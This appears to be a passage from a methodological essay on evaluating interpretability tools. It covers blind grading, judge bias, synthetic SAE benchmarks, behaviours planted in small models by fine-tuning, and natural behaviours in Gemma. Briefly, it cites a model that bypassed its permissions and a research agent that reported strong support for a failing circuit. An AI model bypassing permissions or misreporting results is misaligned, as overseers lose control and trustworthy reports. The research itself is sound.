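The grader needs the answer key but shouldn't know which method produced an answer. Even without a label, an answer that mentions "latent 4,012" obviously came from an SAE. Investigators can instead submit a one-sentence claim in a fixed form, with the evidence in a separate file. The grader scores all the claims in random order, mixed with claims from the instructions-only version and deliberately wrong ones.

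Head numbers should also be removed from the summaries the judge reads. GPT-5, the judge in Haklay and colleagues' study, had also memorized part of the name-completion circuit and gave the right role for six of the 18 heads. In one example from the study, the agent's summary begins by naming layer 9, head 9. A judge that sees this could match the number to the published role even when the description is poor.

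The quality of the evidence should be scored separately from the accuracy of the answers. The referee in Taylor and colleagues' game rated on a seven-point scale how clearly the blue team's evidence supported each accusation, and the team needed at least 4 for every model it accused. This requirement discourages guessing. But the referee had also reviewed the red team's methods, and it is hard to judge an argument fairly while knowing that its conclusion is wrong. A second person who doesn't know the answers could rate the evidence instead.

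Checking the evidence may require rerunning the experiments, as an automated evaluator does in *The Story is Not the Science* (2026). One research agent studying indirect object identification reported strong support for its circuit even though the circuit's measured performance was −4.2 per cent. The paper suggests that the agent may have been repeating memorised work. A grader who only compared the conclusion with the answer key could have given this report full marks.

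Language models are convenient graders, but Dietz and colleagues cite evidence that they favour text from their own model family. The scorer can reserve one model family for grading, or use several graders and exclude any related to the investigator.

Using the same grader to improve a system and to score it can inflate the system's score. Dietz and colleagues took 60 search systems and re-ordered their results with a language-model grader, which improved them according to human judges. When the same grader then scored the re-ordered results, 12 systems got more than 0.95 out of 1, while human judges gave them between 0.68 and 0.72. The grader and the human judges disagreed about which of two systems was better for 18 per cent of pairs, up from about 8 per cent before the re-ordering. Developers who tune an investigator against its judge should expect similar inflation. Keeping the judge's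 identity and prompt secret makes such tuning harder.

People should check a language-model grader by grading a sample of the same answers themselves. The two sets of grades have to be compared answer by answer, because a grader can rank the methods correctly while being wrong about many individual answers. Dietz and colleagues mention research on dialogue systems in which two sets of grades ranked the systems identically, but agreement on individual answers was as low as 0.12 for one measure.

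The people should also grade before seeing the model's verdict, because those who see it first tend to agree with it even when it is clearly wrong. If there are too many answers for people to grade themselves and they can only review the model's grades, Dietz and colleagues suggest slipping in some false grades to see whether the reviewers notice.

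## What a score on a synthetic encoder says about real models

A score on a synthetic encoder measures how well a method works on a model with planted answers, even when the answer key is hidden, the planting leaves no traces and the grading is fair. Most people want to know how well the method would work on a network whose internal workings nobody designed, and inferring that from the score requires a further argument.

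### When failing an easy test counts against a method

Many researchers who build planted tests argue that their test is easier than a real network, so a method that fails it has little chance of working on a real one. Lindner and colleagues make this argument about compiled models, Gupta and colleagues about InterpBench, and Zhong and colleagues about decision trees. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to behaviours with simple causes, calling failure on them "a bad sign for the harder cases".

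The best-known precedent comes from neuroscience. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the 6502, an early microprocessor that engineers understand completely. Each of its transistors helps with some simple operation, such as addition, and none is specific to a particular game. But when Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time and checked which of three video games would still start, disabling certain transistors stopped only one game. A careless analyst could have mistaken one of these for a "Donkey Kong transistor". Other methods also produced plausible accounts that missed how the chip works. Jonas and Kording argued that researchers should validate their methods on systems like this one, where the answers are known.

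A microprocessor is much simpler than a brain, but it also differs in other ways. For example, brains may have many cells that do similar work, and a method that relies on this could fail on a chip but succeed on a brain. The lower-bound argument holds only if the real case is at least as hard as the test in every respect that matters to the method.

Synthetic activations can be harder than real ones in some respects. SynthSAEBench draws each example independently, while in real text a feature such as "this is French" may stay active for hundreds of tokens. Suppose this feature adds 1 to a detector's reading, and random interference adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the readings of ten neighbouring tokens reduces the noise to 0.32. In French text all ten tokens have the feature, so the signal is still 1, about three times the noise. In independent examples, the other nine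 are no more likely than usual to have the feature, so its presence in one example raises the average by only 0.1, about a third of the noise. A method that relies on this averaging would look useless on the synthetic data but could work very well on real text if the interference varies from token to token.

The same objection applies to behaviours. In a blog post about their study, Karvonen and colleagues suggest that sophisticated behaviours, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have better-defined representations than simple ones and so suit interpretability tools better. They still find failure on the simple ones discouraging.

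So how much a failure matters depends on what the method needs. A standard SAE processes one activation at a time, so it loses nothing when examples are independent, and the activations in SynthSAEBench are the sparse sums it was designed for. Its errors there are a serious warning about real models, unless real features are better separated than the planted ones. A failure by the averaging method would matter much less.

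### Why a pass proves less

A synthetic test can't show whether a method's assumptions hold in real networks, so a pass usually proves less than a failure.

Suppose that one in five new methods works on real models, and that 90 per cent of these pass the synthetic test. Suppose also that half of the methods that don't work on real models pass, because the test satisfies their assumptions. The first row of the table shows how much a result should change one's opinion of a method. Each of the other rows changes one of these assumed numbers.

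| Pass rate, methods that work on real models | Pass rate, methods that don't | Chance that a method works, after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 31% | 5% |
| 60% | 50% | 23% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |

In the first row, a pass raises the chance from 20 to 31 per cent, while a failure lowers it to 5 per cent. In the second row, the test leaves out something that good methods rely on, as in the averaging example, so neither result is much evidence. The third row shows what a test builder should aim for. Decoys, objects with nothing planted and structures that break the method's assumptions make it harder for a bad method to pass, so a pass is better evidence. These percentages are invented, and nobody has enough methods with known performance on real models to estimate them.

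### When the generator shares the method's assumptions

A generator that adds up a few fixed directions favours methods that look for a few fixed directions. Citing a good score from such a test as evidence that real networks are built this way is circular.

The answer key can also assume a particular view of what a feature is, which favors methods that share that view. Suppose a network represents the day of the week as one of seven evenly spaced points on a circle. An SAE with one latent for each day could reconstruct every point exactly, with only one latent active at a time. Another method might return the plane of the circle and the angle within it. Both descriptions fit the activations. If the key lists seven directions, the SAE gets a perfect score and the other method finds at most two of the seven. If the key lists one angle, the other method gets a perfect score and the SAE has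 split a single variable into seven pieces. A test designer who thinks of features as directions would probably write the first key without noticing the choice.

Circularity is less of a problem when comparing methods that share an assumption. All the SAEs on SynthSAEBench assume sparse sums, so this assumption doesn't explain why one beats another. Using the same data to compare an SAE with a method that looks for curves would be much less fair.

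### Testing the scores that people use for SAEs

Developers who train SAEs on language models usually compare designs on SAEBench. Chanin examined six of its scores in May 2026. He trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and measured how well each recovered the planted features. He then built synthetic versions of three scores to see whether they would rank the SAEs correctly:

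- Sparse probing uses a few latents to predict whether a planted feature is active, or whether a combination of two or three features is.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on examples where two features always occur together. It then deletes the latents associated with the unwanted feature and measures how much of the resulting bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a classifier for each of four sibling features, deletes the latents that matter most to one classifier, and checks that the other three still work.

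The other scores were sae-probes, automated interpretation and RAVEL. Sae-probes is a version of sparse probing with 113 data sets instead of five. Automated interpretation checks written descriptions of latents, and RAVEL edits facts in a language model, so neither can run on synthetic activations. Chanin also trained four SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, saved checkpoints during training, and checked whether all six scores rose. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and MCC among the 35 synthetic SAEs. The SCR and TPP rows show how many latents were deleted.

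| Score | During training on Gemma | Correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | Rose | +0.49 to +0.87 |
| Sae-probes | Rose | Not tested separately |
| SCR, 10 latents | Fell for two of the four SAEs | +0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents | Fell for all four | −0.64 |
| TPP, 10 latents | Rose for all four | −0.03 |
| TPP, 500 latents | Fell for all four | +0.60 |
| Automated interpretation | Rose | Not possible |
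| RAVEL (disentanglement) | Rose | Not possible |

Sparse probing did best, but it can't separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. With 16 latents, its accuracy at detecting single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Its score also doesn't depend on the latents' directions, as the shuffled SAE showed earlier. Neither does the automated interpretation score, which was 0.790 both before and after the shuffle. TPP, SCR and RAVEL did detect the damage from the shuffle.

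Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP. For SCR the synthetic evidence is strong, since changing the number of deleted latents reverses the ranking. TPP is a more interesting case, because the two tests disagree about it. With 500 latents deleted, it did fairly well on synthetic data but fell as the real SAEs trained. With 10, it rose on the real SAEs but was unrelated to MCC on the synthetic ones. Either result alone would have made one of these versions look acceptable. (TPP also tracked MCC better when it used features too rare for the SAEs to be expected to learn, which suggests that it measures something other than recovery.)

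This study is also somewhat circular. SynthSAEBench defends its realism partly on the grounds that it reproduces results from SAEBench. If some of SAEBench's scores are unreliable, that defence is weaker to the extent that it depended on them. Chanin helped to create both benchmarks. He acknowledges that a score could pass all his checks and still be wrong on language models.

### What changing the generator can reveal

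Chanin repeated the synthetic tests on three other versions of the generator. The table shows how sparse probing of single features with 16 latents and SCR with 10 latents each correlate with MCC among the trained SAEs.

| Version | Sparse probing | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.49 | +0.65 |
| Strengths vary 2.5 times as much | +0.90 | +0.90 |
| Features fire half as often | 0.00 | +0.30 |
| Features fire 1.5 times as often | +1.00 | −0.10 |

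Chanin treats the −0.10 as a failure of SCR but attributes the 0.00 for sparse probing to the unusual way MCC varies with the number of active latents in that version. That may be right, but each new version had only five trained SAEs and one seed. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of five items has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, so neither number is strong evidence.

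The variations are more useful as a check on one of the study's controls. An SAE's score for detecting features it probably never learned should not correlate with its quality, and on the standard version the correlation was only +0.23. It rose to +0.67 when strengths varied more and to +0.73 when features fired more often. The control therefore seems to come close to passing on the standard version because of how often and how strongly features fire there, and nobody knows how often or how strongly they fire in a real model.

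If a result changes when the planter alters a setting, applying it to real models requires knowing the setting's true value in those models. If the result stays the same, it is robust within that family of generators. But all four versions add up fixed directions, so they can't show what would happen if some features were curves or if a feature's direction depended on the context. The planter would have to build those structures in. Another option is to plant a few known directions in real activations, which keeps the natural background, although the planted features are still artificial.

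### The same behaviour planted in different ways

Researchers who plant behaviours in language models avoid many of these problems, because most of the network comes from ordinary training. They still have to choose how to plant the behaviour, and *The Model Organism Lottery* measured how much this choice affects the results.

It used three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military discussions. The researchers planted each one in OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, two small language models, in seven ways. Six are further training on a finished model, using three kinds of data, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated material:

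- conversations that show the behaviour
- documents that convey it indirectly, such as news articles
- pairs of replies, one of which the model learns to prefer, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO)

The seventh, integrated DPO, repeats the DPO stage of OLMo's original training with some examples changed to fit the behaviour. This is closer to how a model might acquire a behaviour by accident.

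The researchers trained 42 models, one for each combination of three behaviours, two base models and seven methods. Another 14 repeat the OLMo cake models with the data in a different order, and five repeat submarine models with newly generated data, for a total of 61. The researchers also made 96 student models, each of which learned a behaviour from the replies of a teacher whose base model differed from its own. Some teachers were the trained models, and others were given only a description of the behaviour in their prompt.

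A stronger behaviour is easier to find, so they adjusted the training until different versions showed a given behaviour about equally often. Among the OLMo models, for example, the rate was 9 to 15 per cent for Italian food and 75 to 81 per cent for submarines. They excluded the document-trained submarine models from the main results because some of these revealed the behaviour in ordinary replies.

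The table shows how often an investigator that didn't know the behaviour could identify it with an activation oracle.

| Models | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| Students of all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of conversation-trained models | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained models | 21.7% |
| Students of DPO models | 5.6% |

Success therefore depended heavily on how a model had learned the behaviour, even among models that showed it about equally often. The ranking of training methods also changed with the behaviour, the tool and sometimes the base model. The other tools were steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes between layers. Reordering the training data made little difference, but the researchers tested this only on the cake models, where the tools generally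 did poorly anyway.

Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons on OLMo, it clearly lowered the activation oracle's success in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues, by contrast, found that mixing reliably weakened the traces of fine-tuning. Some of the unrelated data contained many duplicates, which may have affected the comparison, but someone planting an answer can't assume that mixing makes a test harder.

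The study shows that a tool's score on models with behaviours planted in one way is a poor guide to its score on models with behaviours planted in another. It can't show which way is most like how behaviours arise in real models. A low score doesn't mean that a model organism is realistic, since an unnatural planting method could also hide a behaviour well. Integrated DPO has the best claim to realism, but it changes only one stage of training. The paper suggests that students are harder to read because their teachers' replies lack the odd style of the original planted data, but it doesn't test this explanation. Both base models are very small.

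The results may also fail to transfer because the best ones generally came from comparing the model with a version from before the planting. If a behaviour arose gradually during ordinary training, a suitable earlier version may not exist.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues tested tools on natural behaviours and used experiments to get the answers. They sampled 30 replies from Gemma 3 27B to each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out unexpected behaviours and looked for their causes by editing the prompts and sampling new replies.

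In one conversation, a user asked Gemma about a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The call randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11, but 26 of 30 replies gave the range as 2 to 9 or made an equivalent mistake. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 replies contained the error, so the misleading names were the main cause.

The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out those in between. They then balanced the two groups and removed claims with vague causes, results that didn't repeat, or edits that changed several things at once. This left 1,294 of the 4,433 claims about Gemma.

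A language model read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five requests to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The table shows the AUROC for three predictors.

| Information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
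| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of the tools made Gemini considerably worse. Changing the number of requests, or the number of tokens Opus could inspect in each, didn't help. At every setting, Opus's AUROC with a tool was between 0.012 lower and 0.004 higher than without one, and every 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference included zero. The tools also didn't help with a second model, Qwen3 8B, or on the full set of claims.

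The predictors did use what the tools returned. The natural-language autoencoder made Opus more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. This lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73 to 63 per cent and raised it on false ones from 74 to 81 per cent, so the changes roughly cancelled out. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour. But in a sample of 479 true claims, only three had descriptions that explicitly said the edited part caused the behaviour. Weaker hints of a causal link were common, but they added almost nothing to what Opus could infer from the conversation.

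Karvonen and colleagues contrast natural behaviours with planted ones, where a tool can succeed by showing a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, such as a secret word. In their natural cases, the cause is in the prompt, where the predictor can already see it. This is a plausible explanation, but the task also differed. Earlier studies mostly asked investigators to discover a hidden behaviour, while this one asked them to predict the effect of an edit. Pando used planted rules and also asked for predictions, and SAEs didn't help there either. The type of question may therefore matter as much as whether someone planted the behaviour. Gradients did help in Pando, but Karvonen and colleagues did not test them on natural behaviours.

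One defence of the tools is that they are better at suggesting explanations than at testing them. To examine this, Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, whose training ended before the cases were published. For every case, each model named the published cause within its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The autoencoder may therefore have been unnecessary for finding these explanations, although the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers and may have given hints.

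A natural test also has limits. It includes only behaviours that a simple edit can change substantially, and it excludes tools that intervene on the network, because those could come close to running the experiment. Nobody knows the highest achievable score. The result is still the most direct evidence available that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones.

### Whether developers can simply raise the score

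In most of machine learning, developers can try many ideas quickly and rely on a benchmark to reject the bad ones. Researchers disagree about whether planted tests could do the same for interpretability. One of InterpBench's creators has argued that they could, because a wrong explanation will score badly if the test model is realistic enough and its answer is known. Developers would then not need to rule out every possible way of fooling themselves, and they could improve the tests and the methods together.

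The opposing argument is that a model trained naturally may not have learned the expected algorithm, while a model forced to learn it has a known answer, but its training or algorithm may be unrealistic. On this view, planted tests are very useful, but developers can't assume that raising their scores on InterpBench means their methods are getting better. They still need ordinary scientific precautions, such as controls and attempts to prove themselves wrong.

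Researchers can partly resolve this dilemma by measuring both sides of it. They can check the planted circuit with swaps and compare the network with naturally trained ones, as the InterpBench team did. But the more cautious side has the stronger argument at present. A developer who kept improving an activation oracle on conversation-trained models might only be making it better at reading the traces of that training, and the score would rise either way. It would be safer to develop a method on several kinds of planting, test it once on a kind not used in development, and then try it on natural behaviours.

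A more sceptical objection is that prediction is the wrong goal, since anyone can find out what a network does by running it. Karvonen and colleagues accept that this is true of their own test. The test is meant to show how far to trust a tool on questions that no simple experiment can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

### How to word a claim from a synthetic score

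A claim should name the kind of object that the score came from and the assumptions built into it. For example, it would be wrong to write that the best SAE design on SynthSAEBench "finds 88 per cent of the features in a language model". A defensible version would be:

On synthetic activations built by adding fixed directions, the latents detected their best-matching planted features with an average F1 of 0.88, while classifiers trained on the answer key reached 0.97. The test does not show whether language models also store features as fixed directions that add together.

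The claim should also include how the method's settings were chosen and whether its developers had seen the key. If the key describes only the training data, the claim can't be about what the trained model does. For a planted behaviour, it is better to give the success rate for each training method, along with the size of the models and how often they showed the behaviour. A claim such as "activation oracles find hidden behaviours 41 per cent of the time" is too broad.

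If the generator left out something that a method relies on, the method's failure on a synthetic encoder does not show that it cannot find features in real networks. A paper could report that the method failed even though its main assumptions held, and name any missing property of real activations that might have helped it.

Claims about real models that rest on a tool's past success need the most caution. Karvonen and colleagues cite a report that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This reassures readers only if they take it to mean that the model would not otherwise have bypassed the permissions, which is a causal claim. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such claims as suggestive until an experiment supports them, and separating what the tool revealed from what anyone could have read in the transcript. Researchers could report that the tool's description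 mentioned legitimacy, say whether the transcript did too, and note that nobody has yet tested whether legitimacy affected the model's decision.
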